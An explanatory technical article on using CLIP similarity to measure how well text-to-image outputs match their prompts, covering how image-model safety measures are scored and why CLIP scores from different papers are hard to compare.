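# Using CLIP similarity to measure whether generated images match their prompts, and why safety scores need a relevance score beside them

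## What do relevance and safety mean for a generated image?

The CLIP score is the usual automatic measure of whether a generated image matches its prompt. A text-to-image model takes a written prompt, such as "two red bicycles against a brick wall", and produces a picture. CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021, turns the picture and the prompt into a vector each. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between these vectors, so a higher score means a closer match. Researchers use it to compare image models, and to check whether a model that has been changed to avoid nudity, gore or other unwanted content still draws what people ask for.

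Relevance is how far an image shows what its prompt asked for. The strict version is prompt fidelity, which requires every object, attribute, number and relation to be right. If the prompt is "two red bicycles", an image of one red bicycle fails, and so does an image of two blue ones. Safety is freedom from unwanted content, and someone has to decide what is unwanted. Judging relevance requires the prompt, whereas a safety check on an image usually uses the image alone. A model can easily achieve one without the other, and *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists matching the user's intent and avoiding offensive or unsafe output as separate aims.

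### From a prompt to a picture

Many of the best-known image models are diffusion models. In training, developers add noise to real images step by step, and a neural network learns to remove it. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over about fifty steps, and the prompt influences each step.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion, the open model used in much of the safety research, into three parts. A text encoder, usually CLIP's, converts the prompt into vectors. A denoising network uses those vectors as it removes noise from a compressed version of the image, and a decoder expands the result into pixels.

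The prompt gets its grip through a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step $t$ the network predicts the noise in the current image $z_t$ twice, once with the prompt $p$ and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,[\epsilon(z_t, p) - \epsilon(z_t)]$$

The larger the guidance scale $s$, the harder the prompt pulls.

Nothing in this procedure checks the finished picture. Training rewards likely images rather than faithful ones, which is why, as Lamba and colleagues explain, a model can get the number or colour of objects wrong. Unwanted content comes from the training data. Stable Diffusion's developers used some 2.3 billion English image-text pairs from the web and left in the images that the dataset's creators had marked as possibly inappropriate. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022)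 prompted the model with "Japanese body", "Nigerian body" and so on for 50 countries, generating 100 images for each. Although no prompt asked for nudity, on average 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan over 75% did.

### Four ways to make an image model safer

The bluntest safety measure is to withhold the image. A service can refuse the prompt before generation starts, which OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* calls input blocking, or it can check the finished image and hold it back. Stable Diffusion ships with a filter that checks finished images and replaces any it blocks with a black one. Boykis (2022) got a black image while making an illustration for a blog post about embeddings. Refusing a harmless request like this is called over-refusal.

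Steering leaves the model's weights alone and changes the path from noise to picture. Safe Latent Diffusion, the method that Schramowski and colleagues introduced, adds a third noise prediction for a text that describes everything unwanted, a list of terms running from "hate" to "cruelty". The sampler then moves toward the prompt and away from that list:

$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,[\epsilon(z_t, p) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma]$$

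The term $\gamma$ points toward the unwanted content, and the method sets it to zero wherever the prompt is not moving the image in that direction. The researchers tested several strength settings on prompts that would otherwise have produced nudity. The medium setting produced something like a bikini, and stronger settings added progressively more cloth, up to a dress. The weaker settings take effect only after several steps, so that the composition has time to form. The strongest applies from the first step and can eliminate unwanted content, though the researchers concede that it probably fails to meet their other goal of changing the picture as little as possible.

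Concept removal changes the model itself. In the most common version, engineers retrain the denoising network until its prediction for the unwanted concept ("Van Gogh") matches the original model's prediction for a harmless substitute ("artist"). Other methods calculate the new weights in one step, without retraining. The removal may not last. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) removed the concept "gun" with a well-known method, then fine-tuned the model on four pictures of a dog. The attack success rate, a measure of how often the model can still be made to draw a gun, rose from 0.02 to 0.24.

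The remaining option is to rewrite the prompt. Kim and Qi describe a method called ORES, which uses a language model to filter and reword the user's text before it reaches the image model. Developers also combine measures. *TIDIER* (2026), for example, repairs the prompt and then steers the generation. Commercial services run several checks at once, an approach that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* calls a safety stack.

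### How researchers score safety

A safety test needs prompts that are likely to produce unwanted images. The standard set is I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), which Schramowski and colleagues published with their steering method. They searched Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images, for 26 keywords under seven headings (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and kept the 4,703 prompts behind the top results. Real users wrote these prompts, and most look innocent. An automatic text toxicity checker flagged only 1.5% of them, yet 39% of the images that unmodified Stable Diffusion made from them were inappropriate by the team's own test. An unsafe prompt is therefore one that describes unwanted content or merely tends to produce it, and a list of forbidden words will miss most prompts of the second kind.

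Other sets are more artificial. For CoPro, a language model wrote unsafe prompts, and each is paired with a safe version that leaves out the harmful part. MMA-Diffusion consists of adversarial prompts designed to avoid explicit words but still make a model produce harmful pictures.

The tester generates images from the prompts and passes those images to a classifier. The safety score is usually the share of images the classifier does not flag, although papers tend to report the flagged share, where lower is better. Most papers use one of two classifiers.

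Q16 detects inappropriate content in general. It is named after question 16 of a checklist for documenting datasets, which covers material that "if viewed directly, might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) built Q16 by tuning CLIP on 2,941 images that people had rated from immoral to moral. Images with an average rating below 2.5 out of 5 counted as inappropriate and those above 3.5 as acceptable, and the best version classified 96% of images in these two groups correctly. The researchers deliberately made Q16 over-inclusive because they intended a person to review the images it flagged. Safety benchmarks usually omit that review, so false alarms affect the score.

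Q16's training images include hardly any nudity, so testers pair it with NudeNet, which detects body parts. Its developer, notai-tech, lists 18 labels, including faces, feet and bellies as well as genitals, many with separate covered and exposed versions. Each detection comes with a confidence score and a box around the part. Testers commonly count an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it, as *ShieldCLIP* (2026) does.

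By that rule, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion cut the share of images flagged on I2P from 39% to 9%. The true share of unsafe images is probably lower, because Q16's false-alarm rate is about 9% and the researchers thought most of the remaining flags were mistakes.

Scores from different papers are seldom comparable, even when both papers used NudeNet. The Safe Latent Diffusion team counted only exposed genitals, while Li and colleagues also counted bare armpits and bellies. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports the total number of body parts NudeNet found in images generated from the I2P prompts, which was 646 for the base model (the model before any safety change) and 15 after safety training. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) scores each image as a whole, and an image fails if NudeNet gives a probability of nudity above 0.6.

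The last of these papers also checks NudeNet against human ratings. Five PhD students rated 1,000 images from each of four safeguarded models without knowing which safeguard each model used. They ranked the four in the same order as NudeNet did, but the rates differed. For one safeguard, NudeNet flagged 30% of the images and the students flagged 44%. Automatic safety scores therefore seem fairly reliable for comparing the safety of two methods, but much less reliable for measuring how safe either one is.

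### How researchers score relevance

To measure relevance, testers switch to benign prompts, which ask for nothing unwanted. These are nearly always captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. The model with the safety measure generates an image for each of several thousand captions, CLIP scores each image against its caption, and testers report the average. They repeat this with the base model, and the difference between the two averages is the apparent loss of relevance caused by the safety measure.

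Evaluations usually pair the CLIP score with FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which measures realism by comparing the overall statistics of the generated images with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better. FID ignores the prompts, so shuffling the images until each had the wrong caption would leave it unchanged, while the CLIP score would drop.

A typical set of results comes from *Decoupled Safety Control*. Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any safeguard had a CLIP score of 0.314 on COCO captions and an FID of 25.0. With Safe Latent Diffusion, the CLIP score fell to 0.293 and the FID rose to 36.5. (The paper multiplies CLIP scores by 100, as is common, so it prints them as 31.38 and 29.28.) The safety figures come from different prompts. On the MMA-Diffusion set, Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the share of images that failed the nudity test from 96% to 88%.

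The practice has not changed since *Decoupled Safety Control* (October 2026). In November, Li and colleagues used FID and the CLIP score on 10,000 COCO images to show that their models were still useful after concept removal. In the same month, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, named CLIPScore their "default measure" of whether an image agrees with its prompt. Not every CLIP score compares an image with its prompt, however. *TIDIER* uses a test set of 800 unsafe and 200 benign prompts and computes its CLIP score "against the original images".

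A model can get a perfect safety score and still be useless, which is why a relevance score is also needed. Suppose a model returns a black square for every prompt, even one asking for two red bicycles. NudeNet finds no body parts in a black square, so the model's count on I2P is zero, which beats the 15 of *SafeDiffusion-R1*.

This model would get a low CLIP score on COCO captions. The score would not be low for a model that drew the bicycles properly and returned black squares only for unsafe prompts, as Stable Diffusion's own filter is meant to do, because it leaves out images made from unsafe prompts. Some papers also score those images. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports CLIP scores on the CoPro prompts of 0.298 for the base model and 0.297 with Safe Latent Diffusion.

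## How does CLIP turn an image and a prompt into one number?

A figure such as 0.298 is the average result of a short calculation that the tester's software repeats for every image and its prompt.

### From pixels and words to a cosine

Most CLIP versions accept only square images of 224 by 224 pixels. The software therefore shrinks the picture until its shorter side is 224 pixels and then keeps only the central square. A square picture loses only fine detail, but a widescreen (16:9) picture also loses 44% of its area, so a bicycle near its left or right edge may have no effect on the score.

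The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, from a vocabulary of about 49,000. CLIP's text encoder accepts up to 77 tokens, including two that mark the start and end of the text. If a prompt is too long, the software either stops with an error or drops the excess, which then has no effect on the score. *ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) lists image cropping and the token limit among the main weaknesses of CLIP-based scoring. For longer texts, the documentation for Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, a ready-made implementation, points users to a modified CLIP that accepts up to 248 tokens.

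Two encoders then process the image and the prompt separately. In ViT-B/32, for example, one of the smaller versions of CLIP that OpenAI released, the image encoder divides the square into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, each 32 pixels wide. Its twelve layers combine information from all the patches and produce a single vector of 512 numbers. The text encoder also has twelve layers. It takes the vector that forms at the end marker, which draws on every token before it, and converts that into 512 numbers as well. Because the software compares only these two vectors, it can't check the image for a second bicycle after reading the prompt.

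For an image vector $v$ and a text vector $c$, the score is

$$\cos(v, c) = \frac{v \cdot c}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

The software scales both vectors to length one, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. In an invented example with three numbers per vector, the picture of two red bicycles gives $v = (2, 3, 6)$ and its prompt gives $c = (6, -3, 2)$. Both vectors have length 7, the square root of $4 + 9 + 36$. Dividing by 7 gives (0.286, 0.429, 0.857) and (0.857, −0.429, 0.286). The three products are 0.245, −0.184 and 0.245, and they add up to 0.306, which is the CLIP score. Doubling every number in $v$ would not change the score, because it depends only on the directions of the vectors.

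### Training by matching captions to images

The encoders produce comparable vectors only because OpenAI trained them together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the training data, 400 million pairs of images and text from the web. To collect them, OpenAI searched for 500,000 words and phrases, starting with every word that appears at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each.

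The first approach to training CLIP was to have a network predict the exact words that came with each image. This was slow because people write many different things alongside pictures. A network that predicted the words without regard to their order learned to recognise objects three times as fast. Training the network only to match each image with its text was another four times as efficient.

The matching works in batches of $N$ = 32,768 pairs. The training program computes the cosine similarity of every image in the batch with every text, which makes about 1.07 billion combinations, only 32,768 of them correct. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, the loss that training tries to reduce is

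$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right text for image $i$, out of all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for text $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Training adjusts $\tau$ along with the model's weights. In the released models it is about 0.01, so dividing by it multiplies every cosine similarity by about 100.

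Adding 0.1 to every cosine in the batch would leave the loss unchanged, because the top and bottom of each fraction would grow by the same factor. The loss therefore trains CLIP to score the right caption above the other 32,767, but it doesn't set the cosine a good match should have. In practice, good matches end up around 0.3.

An example in the documentation of OpenAI's *CLIP* shows how a small difference in cosine similarity can become a large difference in probability. The code compares a picture of a diagram with the texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and gives them probabilities of 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. Before the code multiplies the cosines by 100 and converts them to probabilities, the cosine for "a diagram" is only about 0.055 higher than the one for "a dog".

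The CLIP score uses only the cosine similarity between the image and its prompt, without comparing the result with scores for other captions. Without that comparison, even an image unrelated to its prompt can seem to match reasonably well. In an example from Lightning AI, an image of random pixels scores 0.24 against "a photo of a cat".

### A measure built for captions

The CLIP score began as a way to judge captions. Researchers used to compare each machine-written caption with several human-written captions of the same photograph, mostly by counting shared runs of words. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (González-Chávez, Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) shows how this goes wrong, using one sentence about a kid in a park with a kite and another about a dog in a park with a ball. The sentences share most of their words, so BLEU, a popular measure of this type, gives the pair a high score,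 although they describe very different pictures.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed to do without the human captions and compare the machine's caption with the photograph itself:

$$\text{CLIP-S}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v), 0)$$

"CLIPScore" uses CLIP's ViT-B/32 model and puts "A photo depicts" before each caption, which slightly improved agreement with human ratings. The score is the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings, with any negative value set to zero, multiplied by 2.5. No negative cosines appeared in the paper's experiments. The cosines generally ran from about zero to 0.4, so the multiplication stretches the range to roughly zero to one. This makes scores easier to read without changing how captions rank. According to the paper, the factor suits only ViT-B/32, and a score can exceed 1.

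The researchers then compared CLIPScore with expert ratings in Flickr8K-Expert, a collection of 5,664 pairs of photographs and captions, each rated three times on a scale from 1 to 4. They used Kendall's correlation, which measures how consistently two rankings order the same items (100 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). CLIPScore reached 51.2 without using any human captions for comparison. The best earlier measure reached 50.1, and SPICE, which compares the objects and relations in a caption with those in human captions, reached 44.9.

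The absolute correlations, including CLIPScore's 51.2, depend partly on how the ratings are combined. When the researchers averaged the three ratings for each pair before computing the correlation, SPICE rose from 44.9 to 52.9. Other measures rose too, so CLIPScore may well keep its lead over SPICE.

Another test used photographs with two captions, one correct and one with a single noun swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore gave the correct caption the higher score 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People reach roughly 92% on a version that shows them one caption at a time. Some older measures beat CLIPScore on this test when given four human captions, and the best reached 92.1%.

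CLIP had trained on so much of the web that it might have memorised the test photographs. To check, the researchers collected 250 of their own pictures that had never been online and used two captioning systems to describe each one. In 86% of cases, the caption that most of the human judges preferred got the higher CLIPScore.

CLIPScore did much worse when a good caption was more than a description. For news photographs, it agreed with human judges only 65% of the time, while one older measure agreed 93% of the time, because news captions contain many names and events that can't be identified from the picture alone. When people compared a plain description with a livelier comment on the same image, they found the comment more engaging 65% of the time, but CLIPScore favoured the description 80% of the time. Neither failure matters much for evaluating image generators, because the goal there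 is to check whether the picture shows what the prompt literally describes, and CLIPScore did best on literal descriptions.

### When the image is under test

In all of these tests, people had made the pictures, and the score was used to judge the text. With an image generator, the prompt is fixed and the picture may be wrong. The cosine is the same in either direction, so the formula still works. But the 2021 experiments didn't test how well it handles flaws such as a bicycle whose back wheel merges into the wall, so whether the score agrees with people about generated images has to be tested separately.

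*GODIVA* (2021), which introduces a system that makes short videos from text, averages the CLIP similarity between the text and each frame. It also divides that average by the score of a real video for the same text. This ratio measures how close the generated video's score comes to the real video's, which partly makes up for the lack of an absolute scale.

An image model's output, unlike an existing photograph, can be adjusted to raise its CLIP score. *GLIDE* (2021), which presented an early OpenAI image model, compared two ways of making pictures follow their prompts: classifier-free guidance and CLIP guidance, which nudges the unfinished image at each step toward a higher CLIP similarity with the prompt. Classifier-free guidance was nearly always better on measures of realism and variety. But CLIP guidance did better when CLIP score was plotted against FID, and it raised the CLIP score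 much more. This is hardly surprising, because CLIP guidance adjusts images to increase the same score that is then used to evaluate them.

Ordinary guidance can have a milder version of the same effect. *Greedy Growing Enables High-Resolution Pixel-Based Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that developers commonly choose the guidance scale by balancing FID against the CLIP score. In the paper's experiments, the CLIP score kept rising as the scale increased to 16, the highest value tested, while the images became oversaturated and cartoonish.

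The CLIP score may also share a weakness with Stable Diffusion, because both use the same text encoder or closely related ones. If that encoder gives two different prompts nearly the same embedding, the model may generate an image of the wrong one and the score may not reflect the error.

### Why scores from different papers don't compare

A paper usually applies the same settings to every model it tests, so they do little harm to the comparison. Across papers, differences in settings can outweigh differences between models. The most visible setting is the multiplier. *Rex* (2025), a paper on image-generation methods that can also run exactly in reverse, leaves the cosine as it is, while Hu, Leung and Farnia (2025), in *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit*, multiply it by 100. Both credit the measure to Hessel and colleagues, who multiplied it by 2.5. *CLIP Score* in eval-learn, a toolkit for testing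 concept removal, reports CLIP's raw output, which already includes a factor of about 100.

| Source | Multiplier | How a cosine of 0.30 appears |
|---|---|---|
| *Rex* | 1 | 0.30 |
| Hessel and colleagues | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Lightning AI | 100 | 30 |
| Hu and colleagues | 100 | 30 |
| eval-learn | about 100 | about 30 |

Some published scores don't fit any of these rows well. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of cultural bias in image models, reports averages between 3.1 and 3.4, which would be ordinary if they were cosines multiplied by ten. *PiCo* (2025) reports a score of 16.24 for Stable Diffusion. If that is a cosine multiplied by 100, it is well below the 24 for Lightning AI's random pixels, which were scored against a different prompt.

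Readers can divide out a multiplier if the paper states it, but they can't easily correct for the choice of CLIP version, because each version produces its own vectors and its own range of cosines. Hessel and colleagues used ViT-B/32. Lightning AI's software defaults to the larger ViT-L/14, but *Source code for vision_unlearning.metrics.image_and_text*, from another concept-removal toolkit, Vision Unlearning, calls that same software with ViT-B/16.

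The CLIP version can even change which image scores higher. *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) scores two generated images against the caption "A group of zebras grazing in the grass". OpenAI's CLIP models gave the higher score to the one with green land but no actual grass. A version from the company Jina ranked the two as people would, so the paper uses it throughout. One example chosen to justify that decision doesn't prove that Jina's version is better in general, and the paper's scores can't be compared with scores from other CLIP versions.

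Published CLIP scores for the same model can differ widely. Hu and colleagues report about 0.36 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO captions that mention cars or dogs, while Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, report about 0.26 for the same model on 1,000 COCO captions. (Both print the figures on a scale of 100.) That difference is about three times as wide as the whole range in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues, 2026), which lists CLIP scores between 0.281 and 0.314 for eleven models with a safety measure.

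Adding a prefix such as "A photo depicts" to the prompt also changes the text vector and therefore the score. Lightning AI's formula doesn't include a prefix. Leaving it out is probably better for generated images, because many prompts ask for a painting or a cartoon, which the prefix would contradict.

The choice of prompts also matters. Some are harder to draw than others, and the ranking of models can vary with the subject. Hu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored higher than another widely used model on captions with the word "car" (0.361 to 0.357) but lower on captions with the word "dog" (0.364 to 0.372). A test set with more dog captions could therefore produce a different winner. PiCo's developers used 400 prompts from the T2I-CompBench benchmark instead of COCO captions, and eval-learn uses prompts from another benchmark, TIFA.

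Finally, scores depend partly on luck, because each run starts from different noise and gives a different picture, and many testers generate only one picture per prompt. Zhang and Wan did this for their 1,000 captions with four models, then repeated the whole test with two more random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting noise. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came last with two of the seeds and third with the other, when it overtook PixArt-Sigma. Zhang and Wan conclude that a measure with such unstable rankings deserves less trust. That seems harsh for this pair, because their averages were almost equal in the run where the order changed, at 0.2576 and 0.2575. The change in Stable Diffusion 1.5's own average is more useful, since it went from 0.2558 with one seed to 0.2576 with another. If two papers each used a thousand images, a gap of less than 0.002 between their averages could easily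 be chance.

Scores for single images are even less reliable. When Zhang and Wan brightened every pixel in an image by one step on the 255-step scale, a change nobody can see, the CLIP score changed by 0.007 on average and by 0.073 in the worst case. Averaging over a thousand images should smooth out much of this variation.

Machine translation had the same problem with BLEU. According to González-Chávez and colleagues, different teams computed it with different settings and ways of splitting text into tokens, and Matt Post found that this made their published scores disagree. He introduced SacreBLEU, which splits text in one fixed way and reports its settings with the score. Lightning AI's software could standardize the CLIP score similarly, but it offers seven CLIP versions and returns only the score, without the settings used.

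## What does a CLIP score of 0.30 mean?

A CLIP score of 0.30 usually means that an image matches its prompt about as well as an ordinary web photograph matches its caption. Developers have used cut-offs near 0.30 since *LAION-400M* (2021), which introduced a public dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. *LAION-400M* chose 0.3 after looking at examples and dropped every pair that scored lower.

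The cutoff for a good match depends on the CLIP version. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that the DataComp dataset kept the best-matching 30% of its image-text pairs. The cutoff was 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14, so a score of 0.26 would fail with ViT-B/32 but pass with ViT-L/14.

### Why a perfect match does not score 1

A CLIP score of 0.30 is not necessarily bad, even though a cosine can go up to 1. Scores stay low partly because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed this with 5,000 photographs and captions from COCO, and named the separation the modality gap. A modality is a type of data, such as images or text.

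The image vectors and the caption vectors each fill only a narrow cone. The average cosine was 0.47 between two photographs and 0.51 between two captions, even though most of these pairs were unrelated. Two unrelated photographs are therefore usually closer together than a photograph and its own caption. The centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart, on a sphere with a radius of 1.

That distance limits the score. For vectors of length one, the squared distance between them is $2(1 - \cos)$. Matching pairs can't be closer on average than the centres of their groups, so their average score can be at most

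$$1 - \frac{0.82^2}{2} \approx 0.66$$

Real images and their matching captions score about 0.30, so the gap accounts for only about half of the shortfall from 1. The rest comes from ordinary mismatch between a picture and its caption, probably because a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the score for pairs that don't match. If $u$ is the average cosine between an unrelated photograph and caption, the squared distance between the centres is $0.47 + 0.51 - 2u$. Setting this equal to $0.82^2$ gives $u \approx 0.15$, so an image unrelated to its prompt still gets about half the score of a good match.

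### What keeps images and texts apart

Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues trace it to before training starts. Even an untrained network's outputs fall in a narrow cone (in one image network, the average cosine between two outputs was 0.99), and the cone's position depends on the random starting weights. The outputs of CLIP's two encoders therefore start apart, and Liang and colleagues argue that training at a low temperature keeps them apart.

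In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) tried removing every suspected cause of the gap. They shifted one image encoder's vectors to overlap with another's, then trained both encoders on pairs of identical photographs. After training, a simple classifier could tell with 100% accuracy which encoder a vector came from, so the training loss can create a gap by itself. But the centres of the two groups had moved only 0.06 apart, so this effect doesn't explain most of CLIP's much larger gap.

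Captions may cause some of the gap. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) attributes it to images containing more detail than their short captions. In its experiments with synthetic data, the gap shrank when captions described more of each image's attributes.

Two more recent papers disagree about what causes the gap. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, blame dimension collapse, meaning that the vectors don't spread into all the available dimensions. They prove that minimizing the loss would close the gap even between separate cones, unless images and texts occupy different flat slices of the space. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, object that a gap also formed in their simulations, where the points began with equal spread in every direction. In their account, early training flattens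 the image and text groups along the line between them, and later training moves the points only in other directions. The gap can then remain even when each image is closest to its own caption and the loss is near zero. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the first result describes where training would end if it minimized the loss perfectly, and the second describes where it tends to stop.

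The newest experiment again suggests that temperature is a cause of the gap. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained two encoders with identical starting weights on images of handwritten digits. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01 the centres ended up 0.75 apart, and at 0.09 only 0.07 apart. This happens because a low temperature heavily penalizes every wrongly ranked pair. Encoders that can't rank all pairs correctly can reduce the penalty by making all the cosines nearly equal, which crowds one group into a tight cluster far from the other. A large gap can therefore arise without separate starting points, though they may well have contributed to CLIP's.

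Raising the temperature is a poor way to close the gap. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at a temperature of 0.7, the gap almost vanished, but CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50% of images, down from 76%. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap has "no single task-independent consequence or remedy".

The gap is much the same for every pair, which is the most useful finding for reading scores. Chowers and colleagues found that moving one group toward the other left CLIP's accuracy unchanged, so the gap mostly acts as an offset that can be subtracted. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the average image vector from each image vector and the average text vector from each text vector. Someone who has only the scores can subtract a baseline score instead.

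### Ten paintings and a noise image

*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) includes a table of scores that shows the baseline. The paper uses a version of ViT-L/14 to score ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*, against all ten titles with their artists' names. It also scores two other images against the same titles: one of random noise, and one optimized to score highly on all ten but meaningless to a person.

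| Image | Text | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | Its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Painting | The other nine titles | 0.03 to 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Random noise | All ten titles | 0.12 to 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Optimized image | All ten titles | 0.54 to 0.55 | 0.54 |

Random noise does not score zero, and on average it scored slightly higher than a real painting with the wrong title. With the text "Random noise image", it scored 0.28, as high as *The Starry Night* with its own title. That score is reasonable because the text accurately describes the image.

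CLIP scores have a narrow usable range. A famous painting paired with its correct title scores only about 0.15 higher than noise, and the scores of images generated from ordinary prompts vary far less. In *EPIG* (2026), a paper on adding emotion to prompts, the scores fall between 0.29 and 0.31.

A high CLIP score doesn't by itself show that an image matches its prompt. When compared with the title of the *Mona Lisa*, an image optimized for a high CLIP score scored 0.55, while the painting itself scored 0.32. Image models are unlikely to produce such an image by accident, but training or steering a model toward higher CLIP scores makes it more likely. Ordinary features of an image also raise the score. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) found that web images with writing in them mostly scored higher than those without.

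### Reading a score against a floor and a ceiling

A score is easier to interpret as a position between two reference points. The floor is what an irrelevant image gets, and the ceiling is what the base model gets on the same prompts:

$$\text{relative relevance} = \frac{s - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose the floor is 0.15, the base model scores 0.31 and a safer version of it scores 0.29. The drop of 0.02 is only 6% of the base model's raw score, but it is 12.5% of the usable range between the floor and the base score, which is 0.16 wide. The safer model's relative relevance is therefore 0.875. Safe Latent Diffusion's fall from 0.314 to 0.293 on COCO captions was about this size.

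The formula also removes some differences between papers, because it cancels out multipliers such as 2.5 or 100 and any constant that a CLIP version adds to all its scores. GODIVA divides a generated video's score by a real video's. This ratio has a ceiling but no floor, so an irrelevant video could still get about 0.5.

The same fall from 0.31 to 0.29 is 10.5% of the usable range with a floor of 0.12, but 29% with a floor of 0.24, which is what Lightning AI's random pixels scored against "a photo of a cat". Testers should therefore measure the floor with their own CLIP version and prompts. They can score noise images, or they can shuffle the prompts so that each of the base model's images is paired with a prompt written for another. Shuffling is usually better, because it needs no new images and scores each prompt against an actual picture of something else instead of noise.

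Neece, Smetana and Khazanovich (2026), in *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards*, measured a floor this way. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to illustrate 75 reports of injuries at road construction sites, then scored 300 of the images with ViT-L/14. Images scored 0.243 on average against their own reports and 0.178 against the other reports. Experts rated how well the images matched the reports at about 4 out of 5, even though 0.243 is below 0.30.

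The floor was high because every report was about the same kind of place. The two sets of scores also overlapped heavily, with standard deviations of 0.040 for matching pairs and 0.044 for mismatched pairs. If both sets follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen mismatched pair outscores a randomly chosen matching pair about one time in seven. So even with a measured floor, a single image's score is weak evidence that the image is relevant.

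A relative relevance of 1 means that the safer model is as relevant as the base model by CLIP's measure. The base model may itself draw one bicycle when the prompt asks for two, so a model can reach 1 without matching the prompt. Values above 1 are possible when the safer model scores higher than the base model. The formula also doesn't guarantee that people would see an image halfway up the scale as half right; checking that would require human ratings.

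### Calibrating scores against human ratings

Calibration means adjusting a score so that its values match something meaningful, such as the average rating people would give. *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (Gambetti and Han, 2026) collected about 51 ratings for each of 25 pairs, each made up of a photograph and a long description. Ten descriptions were correct, ten belonged to other photographs, and a language model had altered the other five to make them partly wrong. Participants rated each match from 0 to 100, and the ratings were then rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

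CLIPScore ranked the pairs nearly correctly, with a correlation of 0.90, but its values were far too low, with an average error of 0.35 on a scale 1 wide. The raw cosine from Jina's CLIP version had the same problem, with a correlation of 0.92 and an average error of 0.32. Subtracting the set's lowest cosine from each value and dividing by the range reduced the error to 0.11. This is the floor-and-ceiling formula with the set's own extremes as reference points. The correlation stayed at 0.92 because applying the same straight-line adjustment to every value doesn't change it. An S-shaped curve, fitted to separate matching pairs from mismatched ones without using the human ratings, cut the error to 0.08.

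Gambetti and Han also trained an extra layer that nearly closed the modality gap, but the scores' correlation with human judgments fell to between 0.65 and 0.82. Rescaling the scores worked better than using this layer to rearrange the vectors.

The study is small, and the researchers call it exploratory. Twenty of the 25 pairs were either entirely right or entirely wrong, which makes a high correlation easier to get than with generated images, which tend to be partly right. In *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025), which used generated images, the correlation between CLIPScore and expert ratings was only 0.17. Rescaling the scores can't fix a wrong ranking, because it keeps the images in the same order.

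Another approach gives each score a margin of uncertainty. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2025) hides random patches of the image and random words of the caption, recomputes CLIPScore each time, and uses the spread of the scores as the margin. It then adjusts the margins on one set of human ratings so that wide margins go with large errors.

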